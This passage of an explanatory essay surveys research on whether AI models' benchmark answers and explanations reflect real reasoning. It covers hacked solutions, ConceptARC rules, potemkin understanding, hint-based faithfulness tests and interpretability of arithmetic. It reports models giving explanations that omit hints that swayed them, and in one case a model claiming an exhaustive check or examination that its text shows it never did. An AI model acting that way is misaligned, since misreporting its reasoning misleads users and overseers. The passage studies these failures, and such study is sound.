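| Adjusted accuracy | 34.7% | 35.1% | 31.3% |
| Declined to answer | 0% | 13.1% | 22.5% |

With the strictest prompt, accuracy fell by 8.2 points. Correct answers that the panel had counted as hacked accounted for 4.8 of those points, and answers it had accepted accounted for the other 3.4. The models mostly declined to answer instead of finding a proper solution. Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the score on these problems had come from shortcuts, because adjusted accuracy would have risen if the models had been able to derive the answers.

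That conclusion fits the average, but the strictest prompt also prevented some good solutions. Under it, Claude Opus 4.7's adjusted accuracy fell from 41.2% to 33.0%, while Gemini's hardly changed. On contest mathematics, one of the other prompts raised adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models had sometimes taken shortcuts on problems they could solve properly.

Declining to answer also reduced wrong answers from 58.5% to 44.2% of the total under the strictest prompt, which would help on a test that penalizes them.

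Hacked solutions may have fallen less than the panel measured. The researchers based both the prompts and the panel on the same expert labels, so a prompt that describes a proper derivation could lead a model to write something the panel accepts even if the solution is still hacked. The preliminary judge had already shown this weakness when it accepted a model's claim to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867.

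### How far to trust the panel

The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions they could be compared on:

| | Panel: hacked | Panel: sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert: hacked** | 63 | 40 |
| **Expert: sound** | 32 | 158 |

It missed 39% of the hacked solutions and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound ones. Because it missed more than it wrongly flagged, Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds.

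But that depends on how common hacking is. Suppose the panel makes errors at the same rates elsewhere. If 40% of solutions are hacked, it will flag about 35%. If only 10% are hacked, it will flag about 21%, more than twice the true rate, because there are many more sound solutions to flag by mistake. The two kinds of error cancel out when about 30% of solutions are hacked. For most of the models, the reported share among correct answers is below that.

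The real rate of false alarms is probably lower than 17%. The expert sample contained an unusually large share of solutions that had already looked suspicious to the first judge, and the panel flagged only 2.2% of the solutions to easy problems.

A separate calculation better supports the claim that the judges undercount hacking overall. Ren and colleagues used the experts' verdicts to correct the first judge's rates, treating flagged and unflagged solutions separately. For the three panel models, the estimated hacking rate rose from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. However, the calculation includes wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether the 21.0% for GPT-5.5's correct answers is too low or too high.

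The experts may also be wrong. Only one expert labelled each solution, so nobody knows how often two would have agreed. When two experts graded the Olympiad proofs using a marking scheme, they gave exactly the same grade 58% of the time.

### Six primes and the purpose of a question

In Ren and colleagues' main example of a hack, the problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to produce it. The model took the sixth root of the number, about 200,162, and tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200. It then multiplied runs of six primes until one matched.

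They count this as a hack because a numerical search replaced the number theory that the question was meant to test. This objection has some merit. The search works because consecutive primes of this size lie close together, so the sixth root leaves only a few dozen candidates. A model that can do it may be unable to factor a number whose primes are far apart, and anyone who takes the score as evidence of skill in number theory would be misled.

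On the other hand, the search proves the answer. Every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so once the model has confirmed that the six numbers are consecutive primes and that their product matches, no other answer is possible. This seems to meet the requirement that the reasoning establish the answer independently. Ren and colleagues also allow candidate testing when it is an accepted method and the check is conclusive, and it is hard to see how anyone could identify particular primes near 200,162 without it. Taking the sixth root first is arguably the insight the question requires.

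The second argument is stronger if the question only asks for the primes, and the first is stronger if its author had a particular technique in mind. The solution alone doesn't show which is the case, so benchmark authors would have to state which methods they accept for each question, ideally before any model has answered it.

Most of the flagged solutions are less debatable. In one, a model listed the first terms of a sequence (1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9), found a formula involving the golden ratio that fitted them, and gave it as the answer. Many other formulas start with the same terms, so the match was weak evidence. Guessed formulas, guessed answers and extrapolated patterns made up 77% of the hacked solutions in mathematics. Numerical search and enumeration made up about 16%, so most of the cases would remain even if every search were valid. These shares are approximate, because the first judge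 and the experts chose the same category for only 48% of the solutions that both considered hacked.

Recall raises a similar problem. Asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope, one model wrote that it had seen the result before and correctly answered that it was a parabola. Recalling the answer is a shortcut only if the question is meant to test derivation. Ren and colleagues therefore advise against using their audit on questions meant to test recall.

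*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reduces this ambiguity by choosing its questions carefully. Its researchers started with the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam and removed those that only required recalling a fact. They also found questions with more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, requires assuming a number of load cycles. The reference answer uses 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard, so a model could reason well and still be marked wrong. The final set has 79 questions and 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

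### Changes in newer models

Ren and colleagues also compared successive versions of three model families on the same problems. Each family had one judge from outside it, so the rates are comparable within a family but not between families:

| Family | Hacked solutions, oldest to newest version |
|---|---|
| GPT (5.1, 5.2, 5.4) | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro (2.5, 3, 3.1) | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
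| Claude Opus (4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8) | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

The rate fell with every new version except Claude Opus 4.8, which also scored lower than its predecessor. The same reversal appeared with every judge the researchers tried. The audit doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or other models of that generation, so its rates may not apply to them.

Ren and colleagues suspect that training causes the shortcuts. Developers often train models on problems with known answers and reward them for getting the final answer right. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a derivation, just as both get the same score on most benchmarks. To test whether training is the cause, researchers could train two copies of a model, rewarding one for the answer alone and the other for the method too, and compare how often each takes shortcuts. Ren and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

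## Asking a model to explain its answer

An evaluator can also ask a model for the rule or concept behind its answer. If the model states the one that the question tests, this is some evidence that the model used it. But the explanation is also an output, and a model can give a good explanation for an answer it reached some other way.

Explanations are useful because a model's test score can misrepresent its ability. A pupil who has memorised the times tables can answer 7 × 8 without understanding multiplication. Another pupil may understand multiplication but lose marks by misreading the numbers.

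### The ConceptARC puzzles

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) investigated whether models that score well on puzzles made of coloured grids do so by using the concepts the puzzles are about. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. François Chollet introduced this format in 2019 with ARC, a benchmark for humanlike abstract reasoning. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 later scored up to 88% on it.

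The researchers used ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 puzzles on 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all released in the first half of 2025. Each model received the grids either as images or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. It had to return the finished grid and a rule in plain words. For comparison, the researchers used unpublished data from an earlier study in which people solved the same puzzles from images.

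The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three groups:

- **Intended:** the rule uses the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind.
- **Unintended:** the rule fits all the examples but relies on something else.
- **Incorrect:** the rule does not fit the examples.

When four of them independently sorted the same 192 rules, any two agreed on 85% on average.

One puzzle shows grids with several coloured shapes, and the change removes the top shape and the bottom shape. Solvers gave these rules, shortened here:

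| Solver | Stated rule | Group |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Unintended |
| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | Incorrect |

Gemini's rule happened to fit the examples, but it produced the wrong grid on the test.

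An unintended rule can also produce the right grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input, but Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often and take the one with the second-lowest number. In the row 2, 5, 8, each colour occurs once, so both rules give 5. If the row is 5, 2, 8 instead, the correct answer is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5.

### How accuracy compared with the stated rules

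Working from text without tools, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles, compared with 73.0% for people. Working from images, it solved 5.6%. The table compares accuracy with the share of intended rules. "Python" means the model could write and run code.

| Solver and format | Correct grids | Intended rules, all puzzles | Intended rules, correct grids only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 77.1% | 54.6% | 68.4% |
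| o3, text, Python | 75.6% | 57.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini, text, Python | 60.4% | 46.0% | 72.4% |
| Claude, text, Python | 55.0% | 57.5% | 80.3% |
| o3, images | 5.6% | 30.4% | 55.6% |
| o3, images, Python | 29.2% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini, images, Python | 5.8% | 23.5% | 78.6% |
| Claude, images, Python | 6.9% | 14.4% | 57.6% |
| People, images | 73.0% | Unknown | 74.0% |

The figures for all puzzles combine the published percentages for correct and incorrect grids. The figure for people is unknown because the earlier study collected their rules only for correct grids. About 19% of those rules were missing or too unclear to sort, and 91% of the rest were intended.

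On text, o3 and Gemini found the intended concept less often than their accuracy suggested. When o3 could use Python, about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. Claude, by contrast, stated the intended rule slightly more often than it produced a correct grid. It found the intended rule about as often as o3 did, although o3's accuracy was 20 points higher. A small part of that gap arose because Claude sometimes added commas or brackets to its grids, which the scoring program marked as wrong.

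On images, accuracy understated how often the models had worked out the rule. Without Python, o3 solved only 5.6% of the image puzzles but stated the intended rule for about 30% of them. Models often stated the right rule but applied it to a grid they had misread, with the wrong dimensions, shapes slightly out of place or confused colours. The researchers found such errors in 49% of o3's image puzzles and 77% of Gemini's. Python probably helped o3 by letting it analyse the image with computer vision software.

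Writing out the grid is a separate difficulty. In "CleanUp" puzzles, the solver must remove stray cells and copy everything else. o3 solved 47% of these puzzles when given them as text, while people solved 89%. On "Count" puzzles, where the answers are often short, o3 scored 80% and people scored 61%.

The comparison with people is uneven, because people saw colours and could not have used colour numbers as a clue. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits. When they ran 48 puzzles three times, the share of rules in each group was stable overall, but a model's rule stayed in the same group all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles. Gemini might well have found the intended rule for the top and bottom shapes on another attempt.

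### Whether an unintended rule is a mistake

Many rules can fit any small set of examples, and a solver who finds one of them has made a valid inference. Beger and colleagues agree and do not call unintended rules incorrect. In some fields, such as the study of protein sequences, researchers want models to find patterns that people would miss.

Still, ARC-style puzzles are designed for a solver who looks for the simplest rule that fits, and "take the middle colour" is much simpler than Claude's alternative. The colour numbers are also arbitrary, so a rule that depends on them can fail when someone renumbers the colours. Unintended rules are acceptable if a benchmark is presented only as a test of whether a model can find a pattern, but they count against a claim that the model reasons with the same concepts as people.

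Beger and colleagues tested whether a later model, GPT-5.2, depended on the digits by replacing each one with a symbol such as "!" or "?". On the original ARC puzzles, its accuracy fell from 77–81% to 63–67%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, it fell from about 23% to 13–17%. Accuracy may have fallen because the model had trained on puzzles written in digits, because it uses number patterns, or because grids of punctuation marks are harder for it to read.

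### Defining a concept and applying it

A model may explain a concept correctly and then fail to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in this scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme. When asked about those words, it answered correctly that they did not rhyme.

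The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

They call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. Let an interpretation f label every possible example as valid or invalid, let f* be the correct interpretation, and let F be all the interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions S is a keystone if

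f in F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, together imply f = f*

If everyone who misunderstands a concept would get at least one question in a set wrong, a person who answers the whole set correctly must understand the concept. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does, and answer the whole set correctly but get other questions wrong. Its exam score would still predict how it does on similar exam questions, but not how well it can use the concept in other tasks.

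To measure this, Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models could use concepts they had defined correctly. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Each model then had to classify examples, write its own and edit existing ones for the concepts it had defined correctly. The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers on these tasks. For classification, where guessing would be right half the time, they doubled the rate so that 1 means no better than chance.

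| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

Because of the doubling, 0.55 looks worse than 0.40 although the models made fewer errors on classification.

The researchers also had models write an example of a concept and then judge, in a separate conversation, whether it fit the concept. Overall, the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. Among OpenAI's models, the rate was 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini.

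Another test started from MMLU questions. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them and later graded its own answers. It also wrote some deliberately wrong answers, to check that it didn't simply approve everything. The grade was not the expected one in 31% of cases, and the potemkin rate is again double that, 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound because a model can also approve its own mistakes, but only the undoubled 31% is a lower bound on how often something went wrong. A single slip in answering or grading counts, and without repeating the test nobody can tell a slip from a lasting misconception.

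A correct definition may not be enough to show that a model understands a concept, since a student can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. In one study, researchers therefore also required several correct classifications, then checked whether the model could get ten more right. The extra requirement helped only modestly. However, ten out of ten is a strict standard, which a model that is right 90% of the time would meet only about 35% of the time.

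The other objection is that people might fail these tasks too. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they did not give the tasks to people. This is the study's main weakness, because its argument depends on a contrast with people. Many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but could not write one in correct metre. A model could likewise fail because it miscounts syllables, just as o3 failed on images because it misread the grid.

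The study shows that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can apply a concept. Definitions are common in training data, so a model can often recall one. The models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, and current models may fail much less often.

### Planting a hint to test an explanation

A model can also give a sound reason that had nothing to do with its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what caused the answer. Since the true cause is usually unknown, researchers plant one:

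1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, usually a wrong one.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether its explanation acknowledges the hint.

The score is

faithfulness = (switches in which the explanation acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

Suppose a model correctly answers 40 to MMLU's question about daps, a made-up unit, but switches to 28 after reading that a Stanford professor favours 28. Its explanation counts as faithful if it cites the professor, and unfaithful if it instead presents a faulty unit conversion that ends in 28.

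A model might also switch to the hinted answer by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues introduced a method of adding a cue to a question, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. On tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, models followed the cues without mentioning them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU and GPQA. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

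Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open reasoning models on 300 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions. Five kinds of hint added text to the question, and these changed 10,276 answers, about a third of those they could have changed. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint:

| Content of the hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
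| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question give this option as the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The average was 69.7%, and models ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Model size had little to do with it.

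DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its result in the 2025 study. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to mention, and the judge may have been less strict about what counted as an acknowledgement. Both the percentages and the rankings depend heavily on the grading method. When Young graded the same responses using keyword searches and a panel of three other models, the average rose to 82.6%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B moved from seventh place to first.

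The result also depends on whether the evaluator reads the model's reasoning or only its final answer. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of their final answers did. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93% of its reasoning traces and in none of its final answers.

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026), 11 models answering MMLU questions mentioned the hint in their reasoning much less often, in 20.7% of trials. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes in 99.4%. These results do not support Mehta's conclusion that the models deliberately leave hints out, because the 20.7% includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and so had little reason to mention it. Models also tend to report hints when told to look for them. In another test, when told to check for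 hints in questions that contained none, they reported one 68.2% of the time.

Such false reports could make any model seem more faithful than it is. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) accounted for them and still found that reasoning models mention planted cues significantly more often than other models do.

Most of these experiments use hints that point to wrong answers, so they mainly test explanations of wrong answers. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that also included helpful hints. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This result covers only one model and one kind of puzzle, but if other models behave the same way, explanations are least informative when a shortcut leads to the right answer, which is also when a benchmark gives credit.

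### Contradictory answers without a hint

Planted hints are artificial, and models' explanations might be more faithful on ordinary questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful explanations without planting hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that make the same comparison in opposite orders, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. The correct answer is yes to one question in each pair and no to the other.

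Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no when asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro. It reasoned that the river is in India, in the northern hemisphere, while the salt flat is in Argentina, in the southern hemisphere. It also answered no when asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, this time reasoning that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

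The researchers asked 15 models each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or towards no on that type of comparison by at least five points.
- The question with lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against this leaning.

GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest, at 0.04% (two pairs), when it could reason for up to 1,024 tokens. Its rate was slightly higher with a limit of 64,000 tokens, because it made up reasons for answers to questions it had previously declined.

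Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.04% is compatible with the 2025 hint study, in which it failed to acknowledge 75% of the hints that had changed its answer. The hint study counts only cases in which something is known to have swayed the model, while Arcuschin and colleagues count all pairs, including the many in which the model simply had the facts right. A model could be swayed rarely and still fail to acknowledge the influence in most of those cases.

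The contradictions might also arise if the wording of a question affects which facts the model recalls. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the models changed a fact, such as a film's release date, but not the type of argument, which different recall could explain. In about 18%, only the type of argument changed, which recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of the leaning inside one model before it began to reason, but they do not claim to have proved that the leaning caused the answers.

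A related flaw has been found in correct answers to problems from the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for students. One problem is to find every n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one unsuccessful example for n = 2, then wrote that a careful examination had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, though its text contained no such examination. It gave the correct answer, n = 1. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

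### Incomplete explanations and false ones

An explanation that leaves out a hint may still be partly right. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers who run hint experiments mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A model's answer depends on a very large number of internal calculations, and an explanation of a few sentences has to leave most of them out.

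They tested explanations that the hint method had marked as unfaithful. In one test, they replaced the written reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been relying on the reasoning. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one small model.

This test builds on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which cut the model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer stops changing after some point, the model had probably settled on it before writing the rest. The remaining text may still be accurate, just as a person can decide quickly and give the true reason afterwards.

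Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 explanations per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint. With the hint about a professor, this chance reached almost 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B at k = 16. They take this as a sign that the model often uses the hint without having room to mention it. But if every explanation were equally likely to mention the hint, a 13% chance for each would be enough to produce this result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. A user who reads one explanation would then usually see no mention of the hint. For the other two small models, the figure stayed below 50%, and with less conversational hints, such as an answer key in tags, it hardly rose.

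Their strongest evidence separates two ways in which a hint can affect the answer. They first generated reasoning with and without the hint, then combined each with the question in different ways:

direct effect = P(hinted answer | question with hint, original reasoning) − P(hinted answer | question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | question, reasoning written with hint) − P(hinted answer | question, original reasoning)

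The indirect effect measures how much the reasoning alone moves the model towards the hinted answer once the hint is removed. With the professor hint, this effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. The written reasoning therefore affected the answer rather than only justifying a decision already made.

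This does not make the reasoning a truthful account, since a misleading argument for option B would also make a model more likely to choose B. If a model argues for B because of the professor's opinion, someone who reads only the argument will be wrong about how the model would answer without that opinion. An omitted hint shows that the explanation lacks something important, but not that every stated step is false.

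Zaman and Srivastava's own judge was also weak. It found only 31% of the explanations that mentioned the hint, and only 36% of the explanations it flagged actually mentioned it. They therefore repeated their tests of whether the reasoning mattered, using only explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings held.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that models can give different answers and different explanations each time, so a single run cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful. ConceptARC's repeated runs show how much explanations can vary. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict how the model will answer a related question. The observer sees the model's original answer with or without the explanation. If the explanation improves the prediction, it carries information about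 the model, even if it is incomplete. The paper finds that models' explanations do improve these predictions.

Beger and colleagues checked faithfulness more simply, by comparing each ConceptARC rule with the grid the model produced. After they excluded unclear rules and unusable grids, the two matched in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and format. Matches on wrong grids are more informative, because many rules lead to the right grid, and a model could state the intended rule but reach that grid some other way. Coincidence is much less likely when a model states an odd rule and produces exactly the wrong grid that follows from it.

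The matches make the rules reasonable evidence of how the models solved the puzzles. They don't prove that a model used its rule to produce the grid, because it could have found the grid first, during its hidden reasoning, and then written a rule to fit. Testing this would require evidence from inside the model.

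## Looking inside the model for the cause of an answer

Three programs could answer "What month is six months after August?" in different ways. The first looks up the answer in a table. The second moves six places round a circle of twelve months. The third turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, subtracts 12 and returns the second month, February. On a test that pairs each month with every number from one to twelve, all three would get all 144 questions right. The first program would fail on a question about thirty months, because its table has no entry for thirty, but the other two would still give the same answer to every question.

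A programmer could tell these programs apart by reading their code, but a language model has no such code, only billions of parameters set by training. Researchers instead study its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A model is a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from one token to another, and units called neurons process the information at each token.

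### Probes and causal interventions

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict something, such as the answer the model is about to give. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, as it completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They tested at each layer and token whether a probe could identify the answer among 1,000 numbers. The probes did so reliably only at the last token and only from layer 16 onwards, about halfway through the model.

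This shows where the answer becomes readable, but a probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. A probe might detect from the activations for the August question that August has 31 days, which is irrelevant to the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, urges researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information.

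A causal intervention tests use directly. The researcher changes some activations and checks whether the answer changes as the proposed mechanism predicts. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, did this for questions about months in Llama 3.1 8B:

1. Give the model the question about six months after August, and save its activations at the last token in layer 18.
2. Give it an addition prompt, such as "3 + 5 =", which it would normally complete with 8.
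3. During this second run, replace the part of the layer-18 activations that carries the result with the saved version.
4. Read the answer.

If the model finds months by moving around a circle, the saved activations should contain February but not the number 14. If it first adds and then converts the sum to a month, the addition prompt should now produce 14.

It produced 14. Across all the month questions, the model gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting some answers that were 100 too high (114 instead of 14). It never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but the model gave different numbers for them, so at this layer it had not yet converted the sum to a month.

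In the reverse swap, activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer month questions with February. On month questions, such swaps gave the predicted answer about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

Feucht and colleagues used a training procedure to find the part to replace. It searches for whatever part changes the answer as predicted, so it could find one that merely pushes the output in the right direction. But they ran separate searches for months and for addition, and neither search was trained on swaps between the two tasks, so the success of those swaps is much stronger evidence.

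The method also revealed the cause of some errors. In 63% of the cases where the model gave the wrong month, the swap still produced the correct sum (for example, 30 for twenty months after October). In these cases the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month, which its wrong answer alone could not have shown.

### How models do arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether models solve arithmetic problems with a general procedure or remember the answers. They chose prompts that the model completed correctly, 100 for each of the four basic operations, and replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from an unrelated problem. They counted a component as important if this made the right answer less likely. The important components accounted for 96% of the model's performance on a separate set of problems, and about 200 neurons per layer,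 or 1.5%, were enough to keep performance high.

Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of numbers in that range. Others responded to the size of one operand or to whether it was even. Several rules can together give an answer that none of them gives alone. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron raises the probability of results from 150 to 180, another of results that end in 8, and a third of results from 140 to 165. The only number that fits all three is 158.

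The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other sums. Other rules still supported the right answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero. The results were similar in three other models, including Llama 3 70B, which is almost nine times as large.

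These models therefore got sums right without recalling memorized answers or using the method children learn at school. The rules cover sums that the model has never seen, but they don't guarantee the right answer. On sums that Llama 3 8B got wrong, enough rules matched, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support. The models in the study process a number such as 226 as a single token, so a model that processes one digit at a time might work differently.

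Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. That method is correct, so a checker would find no fault in the explanation, but it isn't the method the model used.

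In Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht and colleagues found something closer to a general procedure. The model represents a number by its position on several circles, each of which records the remainder after division by a number such as 2, 5 or 10. For 6 + 8, it computes the remainders of the sum separately:

| Circle | 6 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after division by 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remainder after division by 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
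| Remainder after division by 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

These remainders are consistent with 4, 14, 24 and so on, and larger circles narrow the choice to 14. Just 28 neurons in layer 18 perform this calculation, and the model uses them for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours.

The researchers tested the circles by setting them to a different sum and checking whether the answer changed to match. It did, but only after they enlarged the circles to about ten times their natural size. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind the study, therefore calls the account compelling but incomplete. Activations that large never occur in normal use, so the test shows that the circles can control the answer, but not that they normally do so on their own.

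*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether models use heuristics or structured procedures for arithmetic. The disagreement is partly about how to describe the computation. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 4 looks like a heuristic on its own, but ten such neurons, one for each digit, would give the last digit of every sum exactly. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that the same model may also contain both kinds of computation. For predicting answers to new questions, whether the rules cover every case matters more than whether they are called heuristics or procedures, and the rules in Llama 3 8B don't cover every case.

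### Two routes to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the model, made up of 30 million "features" that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. They traced which features influenced which others, grouped and labelled them, and only then tested the result by changing the activations of the original model:

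| Change | How the model completed the sentence |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" features with "California" features | Sacramento |

The last result is the most informative because a model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to answer "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model takes the two steps, but they also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The correct answer came partly from reasoning and partly from a shortcut, so a model's answer may not have a single cause.

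The study doesn't show how often models reason this way. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published the successes. Even then, it captured only a small part of what the model was doing, which makes negative results hard to interpret. For example, Claude's response to one prompt gave the cosine of a large number and described it as calculated, but Anthropic found no sign of a calculation. The model may have made the answer up, or the method may have missed the calculation.

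The work was also slow. In 2025, understanding the result for one short prompt took a few hours. At three hours per question, one person working full-time would need about 20 years to cover MMLU's 14,000 test questions.

### A pass-or-fail test of the mechanism

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, propose a less demanding approach. An evaluator writes down a few rules that any sound method must satisfy and uses interventions to check them automatically, rather than explaining a whole answer. Their example is a model that turns English requests into database queries.

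A database's schema lists the names of its tables and columns. In one example, the user asks for the "url" from the "safekeeping copy", but the column is named "website" and the table is named "backup". A model should look up these names in the schema. It could instead learn from its training data that "url" usually means "website", but this fails when a database uses another name.

The researchers trained two copies of a tiny model with 33 million parameters, one with the schema in every example and one without it. They then tested both copies with and without the schema:

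| Schema in training | Schema in test | Whole query correct | Names correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

The model that had never seen a schema still got 93.5% of the names right, so it must have learned which names usually go with which words.

For the test of the mechanism, the researchers made 100 pairs of prompts that differ in one word of the schema. They measured how strongly the model prefers the right name to a wrong one, as the difference between its scores for the two, and computed

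Δ = preference with the original schema − preference with the altered schema

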